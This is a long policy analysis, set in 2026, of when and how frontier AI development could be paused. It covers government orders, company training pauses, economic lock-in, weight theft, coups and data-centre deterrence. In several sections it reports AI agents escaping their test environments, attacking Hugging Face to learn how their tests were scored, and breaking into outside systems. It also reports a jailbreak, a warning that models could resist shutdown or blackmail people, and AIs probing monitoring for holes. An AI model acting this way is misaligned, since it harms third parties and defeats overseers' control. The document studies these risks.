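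The people who supervise AI also limit how fast it can go. At Anthropic, the share of interactive AI sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising the AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the next spring, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. A company in a hurry may remove this limit by no longer keeping people in charge.

METR found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or obstacles could appear. These forecasts aren't reliable enough to set a date, but they suggest that anyone who starts arranging a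 pause only once AI research has been automated will probably have months, not years, to do it.

### The government's two interventions in June

How much of that time a pause would use up depends on who imposes it. The American government can order domestic companies to stop, a company can stop its own work, and several countries can agree to stop and check on one another.

The Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly a company can withdraw a deployed model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, not only the foreign nationals whom the order covered. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls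 of this kind.

The government had reacted to a jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It then built a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which it says blocks the method in over 99 per cent of cases. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, government testers examined the safeguards, and customers regained access to Fable on 1 July.

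Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. On 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies, and on 9 July, after further government testing, it released the model to everyone.

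OpenAI was complying with a request. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary early access for the government and forbade mandatory licences for releasing models. When reporters wrote that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official answered that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### OpenAI's two pauses

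OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, both times because its agents had escaped their restrictions. By the company's account, it discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face that had ended a week earlier. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

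The autumn pause came much faster. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models at about the same time and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data.

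| Case | Trigger | Stop | Restart | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | jailbreak report | 12 June | 1 July | all customer access |
| GPT-5.6 | security concerns before launch | 26 June (limited preview) | 9 July | wide release |
| OpenAI, summer | 20 July | by 18 August | 28 August for the largest run | some reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, autumn | 20 September | about 20 September | 1 October | reinforcement learning and internal use |

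OpenAI's autumn pause is the best example so far of a company stopping the research itself, since it covered the company's own use of its models as well as their training. But *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Any rivals that had stopped too would have spent those weeks waiting for a company that was already training again. Both pauses also ended once OpenAI had fixed specific security problems. If companies paused because AI was about to automate research, they would have no comparable fix to wait for.

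### How far AI would advance during a wait

A verified international stop takes longest to arrange, because the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to put in place. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in 12 months and 64-fold in 24. If models could do 16-hour tasks when governments agreed to stop, then a year later their successors could do tasks that take about three weeks of full-time work, and after two years, tasks that take about six months.

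| Task length doubles every | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |

The calculation assumes that nobody stops until the equipment is ready. Governments could instead begin with a cruder halt, as in *AI 2040*, or the United States could stop its own companies first, though China might then catch up. The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time, which is optimistic if AI is already speeding up the work.

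An assessment like METR's takes about two and a half months, and the equipment takes another one to two years. A fully verified stop would therefore come roughly 15 to 27 months after the first good evidence, not counting negotiation. If AI takes over AI research at the end of 2027, preparations had to start by September 2026 at the latest. If it happens at the end of 2028, they have to start between September 2026 and September 2027. So people who want to pause at the threshold with Chinese cooperation need governments to start preparing almost immediately.

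The same calculation gives about three months for a domestic order, nearly all of it spent on measurement. Regulators could shorten that time by requiring companies to report their figures every month.

### Could the brakes reach research?

The events of June give some support to people who trust governments to act in time. The Commerce Department used its existing powers to cut off two of the world's most capable models within a day, and OpenAI held back a launch after only a request. Only a few companies could be close to automating AI research, and most of them are American, so an official who wanted to stop their training would know which companies to contact.

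But neither intervention stopped the research. According to METR's report, Anthropic finished training three more unreleased models between July and October, and those models produced the evidence of a doubled pace. The government came closest to interfering inside the laboratory by accident, when its June order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable and Mythos. Both interventions concerned misuse by outsiders, especially for hacking. Customers can't misuse a model that stays inside the company and speeds up research, so such a model might never prompt this kind of alarm.

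OpenAI's pauses did extend to research, but only after its agents had caused or nearly caused harm. METR's November assessment was a better test of whether people would act on a measurement alone, because it described a danger that had not yet caused an accident. The US government did not order a slowdown. Anthropic postponed a training run and adopted a short waiting period, which its head described as a start. On this evidence, governments can act quickly against a visible problem with a released product, but it is much more doubtful that they would act on a disputed estimate of research speed while the companies are earning more than ever.

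Four steps could show within a year whether the threshold would be noticed and whether development could stop in time. OpenAI and Google could give an outside evaluator the same access that METR had at Anthropic, to show whether the estimates agree closely enough to use. Each company could name in advance the result at which it would stop and how it would measure that result. The American government could order a one-week halt to all frontier training as a drill and record how long it took to confirm that every company had complied. The United States and China could each open one data centre to the other's inspectors to test the monitoring before they depend on it. If the drill took a few days and the estimates gave a year's warning, waiting for the threshold would be a workable plan for an American pause. If companies challenged the order in court, or if the evaluators still could not tell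 1.4 from 2.9, the only reliable way to stop before the threshold would be to stop well before anyone was sure it was close.

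## Does stopping get harder as economies and militaries come to depend on AI?

Good measurements might show that AI is about to automate AI research, but somebody would still have to decide to stop. Many people who favour an early pause expect that decision to get harder every year, as companies, governments and armed forces come to depend more on AI. Others think fear of AI will grow faster than dependence on it.

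This worry predates modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A government can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained part of the reason in 1989. Each new user gives a technology's makers money and experience to improve it, and gives other companies a reason to build compatible products. Later users then have more reason to choose it, even if a neglected alternative would have served them better, an effect economists call lock-in.

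Governments have sometimes phased out a widely used technology. In the 1970s manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. By 1996 rich countries had almost completely stopped making CFCs. The phase-out was easier because chemical companies could sell substitutes and people could keep the refrigerators they already had.

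Attempts to limit fossil fuels have gone much worse. In 1992 governments signed a treaty meant to prevent dangerous climate change, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. To cut emissions, countries had to replace power stations, cars and heating systems, and the owners of mines and oilfields were counting on selling what was still in the ground.

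People could keep the AI they already have during a pause, just as they could keep using existing equipment when CFCs were phased out. But AI investors, like the owners of oilfields, have already paid for future growth.

### Relying on today's models

A halt to training would leave existing services running, so a business that depends on a current model would lose nothing when the halt began and could keep finding new uses for that model. Rodriguez thinks today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy, and that people have barely begun to use them.

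Company data give a similar picture. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) are economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In *AI and the global economy*, they report that nearly 80 per cent of firms indicated in recent earnings calls that they planned to automate more of their production. The median estimate they cite is that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. Much of that gain would come from companies reorganising their work around AI, which they could continue to do during a pause.

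People can also be attached to a model without wanting a better one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back within days.

Reliance on existing models makes a pause harder when the pause has to restrict those models too, which may be necessary once they can do most AI research. Businesses and hospitals that had built their work around them would then have a direct reason to object. Pausing early avoids this problem, which a late pause would probably face.

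### Spending that assumes better models

Companies' investment in AI is a more serious obstacle, because much of it will pay off only if models keep improving. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, which run the biggest cloud data centres, will spend over $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026. By some estimates, AI investment added roughly one percentage point to American economic growth in 2025. The industry expects global AI investment to rise from $500 billion today to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030.

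Companies are increasingly borrowing to pay for this. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* gives the International Monetary Fund's figure for the hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds (bonds from companies that lenders consider safe).

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI firms' share of the value of the US stock market | 24% (2022) | 40% (2025) | Aldasoro and colleagues |
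| Money AI firms raised through bonds in a year | $79 billion (2023) | $243 billion (2025) | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| Hyperscalers' share of global investment-grade bond issuance | under 1% (2024) | 10% (2026) | The Business Times |

These debts have already changed what officials expect from a fall in AI shares. In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist said that companies were funding the boom mostly with equity, so a fall would not necessarily spread to the rest of the financial system, according to the Swedish business site Realtid. A year later the IMF's Athanasios Vamvakidis told reporters that "an AI market correction will affect the real economy".

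A pause could cause such a correction. If AI firms make up 40 per cent of the stock market, halving their value would cut the whole market by 20 per cent. Households that own shares would spend less, and lenders would become more cautious. The IMF calls AI investment a "key engine of growth" that has helped offset the economic effects of the war in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). Governments would also struggle to limit the damage. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) explains that high public debt and rising inflation leave them much less room than they once had to support the economy.

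Losses at one company could also spread to others through circular financing, in which a cloud company buys a stake in an AI lab and the lab promises to buy computing power from it for years (Fortune 2026, reporting on a BIS warning). Vamvakidis and Wu counted 14 such deals since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a pause left a lab unable to keep its promise, its investors would lose both the expected revenue and part of the value of their stake.

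So a pause would probably have cost the economy much more in 2026 than in 2023. But the cost may not keep rising, and several things could reduce it.

During a pause, companies could use chips meant for training to serve customers. They would also save what they now spend on developing the next model. At Anthropic, that spending takes almost all revenue, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. A shared pause might therefore raise profits for a while, even as it lowered share prices. Profits might not stay high, though, because companies unable to launch better models would have to compete on price. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the price of processing text with AI has already fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024.

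A shared pause might also keep investors from wasting some money. The BIS economists think each company may be spending so heavily because it expects only a few winners. In their model, this competition raises spending so much that the industry's total gain shrinks, and in bad cases the industry loses money overall. If every company stopped at once, none would have to keep spending to match its rivals.

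The AI boom may also end without a pause. Canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s were real breakthroughs, but they attracted more money than they could repay, and each boom ended in a recession. By 19 November the Nasdaq, the American exchange where many technology companies are listed, had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October. After a crash, a pause would cost investors less because they would already have taken much of the loss. But a government might respond to a crash by subsidising AI companies, which would put its own money at stake.

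### What Anthropic told its investors

On 19 November Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares on a stock exchange. It raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The valuation was more than 18 times the $81 billion a year the company was earning at the end of October, so buyers were paying mostly for growth.

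Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares, that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. He thinks the company is willing to admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If he is right, a pause at the threshold of automated AI research would stop Anthropic just short of what it told investors it needed to do.

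Anthropic also has bills that a pause would not reduce. By 30 September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Some of those contracts may be cancellable, because Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion whatever happens. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that an agreement with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December. That is $37 billion a year, nearly half of Anthropic's current annual revenue. These costs are fixed, while customers mostly pay for what they use, and Anthropic warned that slower growth could make it harder to repay its loans.

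The effect of a pause on Anthropic would depend heavily on who else stopped. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If Anthropic paused alone, many customers would probably move to newer models from other companies. If every company paused, there would be no newer models to move to. If only American companies paused, the best freely downloadable models would catch up with Anthropic's in about four months, going by an Epoch AI estimate that Yeni Şafak cites. Some of those models are Chinese, and one costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Investors therefore have a much stronger reason to oppose a solo pause than an international one.

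Listing its shares also puts more pressure on a company. Straight Arrow News points out that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot, analysts might judge Anthropic too slow and too cautious, even if its caution was justified. The listing also made thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and the value of their holdings now changes daily with the share price.

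*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by the newsletter writer itbb, argues that the financial pressure was already there. Anthropic weakened its safety commitments in steps, each at a higher valuation. In October 2024 it replaced numerical limits with looser descriptions, and in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion, it dropped its promise to pause. The dates fit itbb's argument, but they don't show that money was the cause. The value of every leading AI company rose over those years, so each later change would have come at a higher valuation whatever the reason for it.

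Anthropic's leaders still have considerable freedom to pause. In Mowshowitz's reading, a special share lets the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay, so other shareholders could not easily replace them for pausing. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh the public good against its shareholders' interests. It had $131 billion in cash before the listing, more than the SpaceXAI agreement would cost.

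It used some of that freedom eleven days after the listing, when Amodei announced the six-week delay to the next model's training and the 14-day waiting period. These steps are small, but the company took them while investors were already nervous about AI. OpenAI may list its shares in 2027, so if AI research is automated around 2028, two of the leading companies could be answering to public shareholders by then.

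### Lobbying and persuasion

Companies can also spend money to stop a government from imposing a pause. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others started Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support politicians who oppose strict AI rules. But another AI company, Anthropic, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

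Investors don't always resist restrictions. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) attributes more than half of Amazon's record quarterly profit to Anthropic. Yet according to media reports, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 and reported it to the White House, leading to the June order against the model. Fortune notes that Amazon also sells competing models. A company might therefore welcome a restriction on one rival and still oppose a pause that covered everyone.

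AI systems might themselves persuade people not to pause. Millions of people already ask chatbots about politics, and a company that opposed a pause could train its chatbot to argue against one, or use AI to write to every voter and legislator individually. A misaligned AI might argue against a pause without being told to. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors that its models could "resist shutdown" and even blackmail people into keeping them running.

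There is little sign that any of this affected the debate about pausing in 2026, and people who want a pause could use the same tools. But the risk grows with capability, because supporters of a late pause would have to overcome arguments from much more persuasive systems than supporters of an early one would.

### Armed forces

The Pentagon has already had to consider what it would do without a particular frontier model. In late February 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told government agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to replace it. The dispute was still unresolved in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

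The six months suggest that the military was using Claude for work that officials could not quickly move elsewhere. But this is dependence on an existing model, which the armed forces could keep using during a halt to training. The dispute matters more as evidence of political pressure, because a government that punished a company for limiting how soldiers used its current model would probably object more strongly if the company refused to build the next one.

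Fear of falling behind differs from dependence. An army that used no AI might fear a rival's AI even more than an army that used it everywhere. The fear depends on how much generals think better models would help them fight, which will probably increase as models improve. Computer security is the clearest example. In more than 70 per cent of the cases reported so far in 2026, attackers exploited a software flaw before its maker had any real time to fix it, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. They expect frontier models to speed up both attack and defence, so a country that stopped alone would worry about falling behind in both.

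If both sides stopped and each could verify that the other had, neither would have this reason to continue. An agreement to do this would be easier to reach before militaries put large numbers of frontier chips in secret facilities, which would be the hardest places to inspect.

### Fear and anger as a source of will

Waiting would make a pause easier if public alarm grew faster than companies' and governments' dependence on AI. Much evidence from 2026 supports this, beyond the two thirds of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast. By August, Anthropic expected to list public hostility to AI and data centres among the main risks to its business, according to a CNBC report that Gizmodo summarised. After the midterm elections in November, CNBC's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026) named "voters' stinging rebuke of AI" among investors' chief worries, and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq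 trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reported that investors also feared a crackdown led by Democrats.

People inside the industry moved in the same direction. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic's June call for a way to slow AI down came days after it filed confidentially to list its shares. Employees of AI companies signed a public letter about the pace of development in July, and by September Amodei and Altman were both calling for pacing.

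Job losses could add to opposition to AI, although there had been few by 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues call worker displacement limited so far. Between 2023 and 2025, American employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the sectors most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. If the firms that talk of automating more of their work do so, many more people will have a personal reason to oppose AI.

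However, anger about AI may not produce a pause. Voters who lose their jobs to AI will mostly lose them to existing models, which would keep running if training stopped. These voters may instead ask for taxes on AI companies, job protection or cheaper electricity. Campaigns against data centres come closer to producing a pause, because AI companies need data centres to train larger models, but a company short of space could still give training priority over customers. Pollsters who ask whether AI is moving too fast don't learn whether people would accept a fall in their pension savings to slow it down.

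Incidents are a better source of political will for a pause, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But nobody can count on an incident that is frightening enough to cause a pause and small enough to recover from.

### Which grew faster in 2026

Public will to stop AI development and dependence on AI both grew quickly in 2026, and the will to stop grew much faster in the second half of the year than in the first. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but by December Anthropic and OpenAI had both delayed some of their training.

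Dependence was still probably stronger than the will to stop. Investors and companies signed contracts that run for years, including one between Anthropic and Amazon that lasts until 2036, while the public and the company heads mostly expressed opinions, which they can change quickly. Each delay lasted days or weeks, and no government ordered one. The companies gave up very little compared with what they raised. The will to stop grew enough to make small slowdowns normal, but not nearly enough to produce a pause.

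This strengthens the case for an early pause, though by less than its advocates sometimes claim. The cost of stopping depends mainly on investors' expectations, which can collapse. If AI shares fell sharply in 2027, a pause could become easier than it was in 2026, and anyone who had argued for pausing quickly because of the size of the boom would have been wrong, at least about that year.

Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend its training delay. If it does, and its shares hold up, other companies will have less reason to say that investors would never allow a slowdown. If OpenAI's prospectus tells buyers that its growth depends on automating AI research, the company will find it harder to defend a pause at that threshold later. The prospectus could instead say that OpenAI may stop training for safety reasons, so that shareholders could not later claim a pause surprised them.

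The important question about new bills in Congress is whether they would restrict the training of more capable models or only deal with jobs and data centres. Pollsters could ask voters whether they would support halting training if their existing AI services kept working but their savings lost a tenth of their value.

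## The risks of holding dangerous models through a late pause

When a late pause begins, somebody already has models that can do most AI research, or even match top experts at nearly all desk work, and must keep them safe until the pause ends. Bostrom mostly leaves this danger out of his calculations, in which a finished system causes a catastrophe only after its developers launch it. But during the pause, thieves could copy the models, the models could act against their developers, or the people in charge could use them to take power. A party could also leave the pause and race ahead, starting from a model already close to an intelligence explosion.

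### Theft

Training a frontier model takes months and more than 100,000 chips, but its weights fit on a few hard drives. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In a late pause, the stolen model could also do the work of a large team of AI researchers. A rival a year behind could use it to start its own intelligence explosion while everyone else kept to the pause.

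In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's earlier models, which helps DeepCent stay close behind. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in October 2025 that such a theft was "quite plausible" because the United States and China constantly hack each other. He also said that security experts at the major labs assume Chinese intelligence has already got into their systems. That account is secondhand, and a spy inside a company's network has not necessarily reached the weights.

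In 2024 the research institute RAND described 38 ways to attack model weights and defined five levels of security, the highest of which could probably withstand a priority operation by the most capable intelligence services. RAND thought companies would need to invest much more over several years to defend against such services. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, examined weak points including the chip supply chain, the power supply and the labs' own staff, and doubted that the labs could adopt the security culture they would need. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to improve the security around its weights, so it was apparently not satisfied with its protection either.

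The risk grows with the length of the pause. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its best model's weights. The chance is under 3 per cent over a three-month pause, but 41 per cent over five years, which is how long companies hold top-expert-level AI in *AI 2040*. If five companies each hold such a model and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses its weights within five years is 93 per cent. Security that is good enough for a short pause by one company could easily be too weak for a long pause by several.

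*AI 2040* relies on heavy physical protection. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards who search everyone for USB drives. For example, copying out 5 terabytes of weights would take about 25 years at 50,000 bits a second, but only 11 hours at a billion. The slow connection could carry roughly a thousand words a second, which might be enough for a safety team but not for millions of customers. A company that kept selling its most capable model during the pause would therefore need a faster connection and lose much of this protection.

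### Misbehaviour inside the lab

Safety researchers can learn little from a model they never run, and a late pause is most useful if the model does much of the research itself. To do that research, the model needs access to code, chips and other models. If it is misaligned, it could use that access to escape or to tamper with its successors.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI can get out of a lab during internal work. METR investigated and reported in August that 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored their tests, and were less interested in stealing the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI took another four days to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

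According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic also disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

These agents were taking hacking tests, so they were already trying to break into things. A model doing alignment research might have less reason to attack anyone. But companies have to run hacking tests to learn how dangerous a model is, and would presumably run more of them during a pause. The slow discovery is at least as worrying as the attack, because a more capable model that had a week before anyone noticed could copy itself elsewhere or hide what it had done.

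In *AI 2040*, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the top-expert-level models do and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander writes that if some of the monitored models escaped anyway, people would prepare to trade with them instead of treating them purely as enemies. He accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

A model would be easier to supervise during a pause than in a race, because companies would have time to repair their test environments and less reason to adopt methods that make its reasoning unreadable. So the Hugging Face attack isn't a reason to keep racing with such models, though it does suggest that developers should not rely on being able to contain them.

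### Power in a few hands

During a late pause, a few people might control human-level AI while everyone else waited. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list concentration of power and AI takeover among the grand challenges that rapid AI progress would bring.

Kokotajlo compares AI with nuclear weapons in the interview by Rodriguez and Cox. A president can't realistically use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator, because threatening to destroy the country's own cities would not help much in a political struggle. Superintelligence would help with almost everything, including such a struggle. Top-expert-level AI would be less powerful, but it could still replace many of the officials, engineers and analysts whose refusal to cooperate can stop a coup.

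Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this danger an AI-enabled coup and discusses it in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. In 2025 he and two colleagues described three things that would make such a coup easier. Leaders could replace staff with AIs loyal only to them, someone could give AIs secret loyalties that were hard to detect, and a small group could have sole access to the most useful systems. A late pause could prolong that sole access if only one company had reached human-level AI.

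Kokotajlo calculates that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best models, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. He wants companies in several countries to have comparable AI. He told Lawfare that even several frontier companies could become a monopoly if they were all in one country, because its government could nationalise them. He would also require companies to publish how they train their models, so that courts, legislatures and outsiders could check the models for hidden loyalties.

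Spreading human-level AI more widely makes a coup less likely, but it gives thieves more places to steal from and allows more projects to break out of the pause. If one company paused alone, as Bostrom would prefer, there would be fewer copies to guard, but that company's managers would control all of them. That control would not last long, though, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up.

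### Dry tinder

Anyone who breaks out of a long pause could move much faster than was possible before it began. In *AI 2040*, companies keep building data centres while regulators hold back dangerous new algorithms. Davidson objects to this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares it to people stopping a fire outside their city, then building enormous structures out of dry tinder to study and guide it. If they lose control of the fire, it will burn through the city far faster than it would have at the start.

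By his reading of the scenario's figures, the world's computing power for AI grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, then roughly another 100-fold by 2040. He also cites an AI Futures Project estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo gave a lower figure to Lawfare, about three times. If computing power has grown by a factor *C*, and each tenfold increase multiplies the speed by *f*, then the explosion runs

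*f*^(log₁₀ *C*) times as fast.

The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year when the deal began.

| Growth in computing power | Each tenfold increase triples the speed | Each tenfold increase makes it five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times (2033) | 41 days | 15 days |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 4.5 days | 14 hours |

In the comments on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader objected that some steps take time however much computing power a project has. A researcher who has to wait a week for an experiment's results can't get them sooner by buying chips. If 5 per cent of the year's work, about 18 days, could not go faster, the fastest case in the table would take almost 19 days instead of 14 hours. This is a strong objection to the most extreme figures, though 19 days would still give a government very little time to respond.

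The table is also optimistic in one respect. *AI 2040* expects two months to pass between top-expert-level AI and superintelligence. If a deal collapsed while companies held AI at that level and had 100 times the original computing power, those two months would shrink to between two and a half days and a week, not counting delays from steps that can't be sped up.

Algorithms accumulate along with chips, because companies in the scenario must publish their research. A country that broke the deal could almost immediately start using every algorithm regulators had banned. More companies and countries also acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, so more parties have to keep their promise.

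Davidson thinks this makes the pause unstable and its failure worse. If one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, any government that suspected a rival of preparing such a project would be tempted to start its own first.

How much the build-up matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion had a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the chance of extinction was 10 per cent, the build-up could create a danger that did not exist before.

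### An agreement to destroy the chips

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem, which Davidson had raised in his comments on a draft. Its answer, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction, is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where each country's data centres would be exposed to the other's forces. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize China's data centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Both countries would be left with roughly the chips they had before the deal.

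Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe. He told Lawfare that countries could carry out the rest of the plan without it, at greater risk. He also thinks they might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway if a deal collapsed and each feared the other was racing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that putting the data centres in third countries would let governments destroy them without bloodshed and avoid a world war.

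Davidson doubts that governments would detect a violation, respond to it and accept the downsides of responding in time. Inspectors might take several days to confirm cheating. By then the intelligence explosion could be over, or the cheating country could have copied its new weights and algorithms elsewhere, giving it a head start in rebuilding. The country could also set millions of expert-level AIs to search for holes in the monitoring. He suggests that every country train its AIs to refuse such work.

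Destroying the data centres could take days too, if the cheating country had prepared to defend them and had disabled the chips' shutdown mechanism. Davidson proposes keeping each country's forces far from its own data centres. That gets harder once more than two countries have frontier AI. If Europe's data centres were split between places China could attack and places the United States could attack, neither country could stop a European project without the other's help, and China and Europe could plan an intelligence explosion together.

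Davidson worries most that nobody would choose to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each country expects retaliation if it fires first. Here, the wronged country would hesitate to destroy the cheat's chips because it would expect retaliation, so the cheating would go unpunished. Destroying data centres would also not be enough. Factories could quickly replace the chips, and AI-run robots could quickly rebuild the factories, so the countries would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to get American export controls on its chips lifted, and expects far stronger pressure against destruction on this scale.

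China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In the scenario, by 2040 the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20. The old chips in storage would survive, and the United States owns 80 per cent of those and China 8. Destroying everything else would increase America's advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. It would also give an American president who wanted to race a reason to welcome the deal's collapse.

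Davidson's proposed fix is to let very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. Even a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year adds up to a chance of almost 10 per cent over a decade.

Other critics doubt that the host countries would agree. One quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* couldn't imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres there, especially if Canada's appeal was that the United States could easily attack them. Mowshowitz replies that this isn't an especially hard part of the problem if the economic terms are good. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than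 countries with their own interests. He adds that making data centres vulnerable doesn't necessarily make a deal stable. Another critic of the AI Futures Project's plan says it explains the stalemate over destruction in detail but gives no procedures for making the decisions the deal would require.

Davidson is sympathetic to the plan overall, and the AI 2040 team called his criticism constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. According to the scenario's own supporting material, building so many data centres is a good idea only if monitoring and destruction are both reliable, so Davidson's doubts about governments' willingness to act are a serious problem for the plan. An agreement whose enforcement would wreck both countries' economies might deter an open violation in its first years. It would be much less convincing in the late 2030s, when the destruction would cost most and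 governments would have the least time to decide.

### More chips or better algorithms

Davidson would start with the opposite of Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and companies would improve AI slowly through better software. With much less computing power available, a breakout would be slower, and governments could more easily stop again whenever they needed to.

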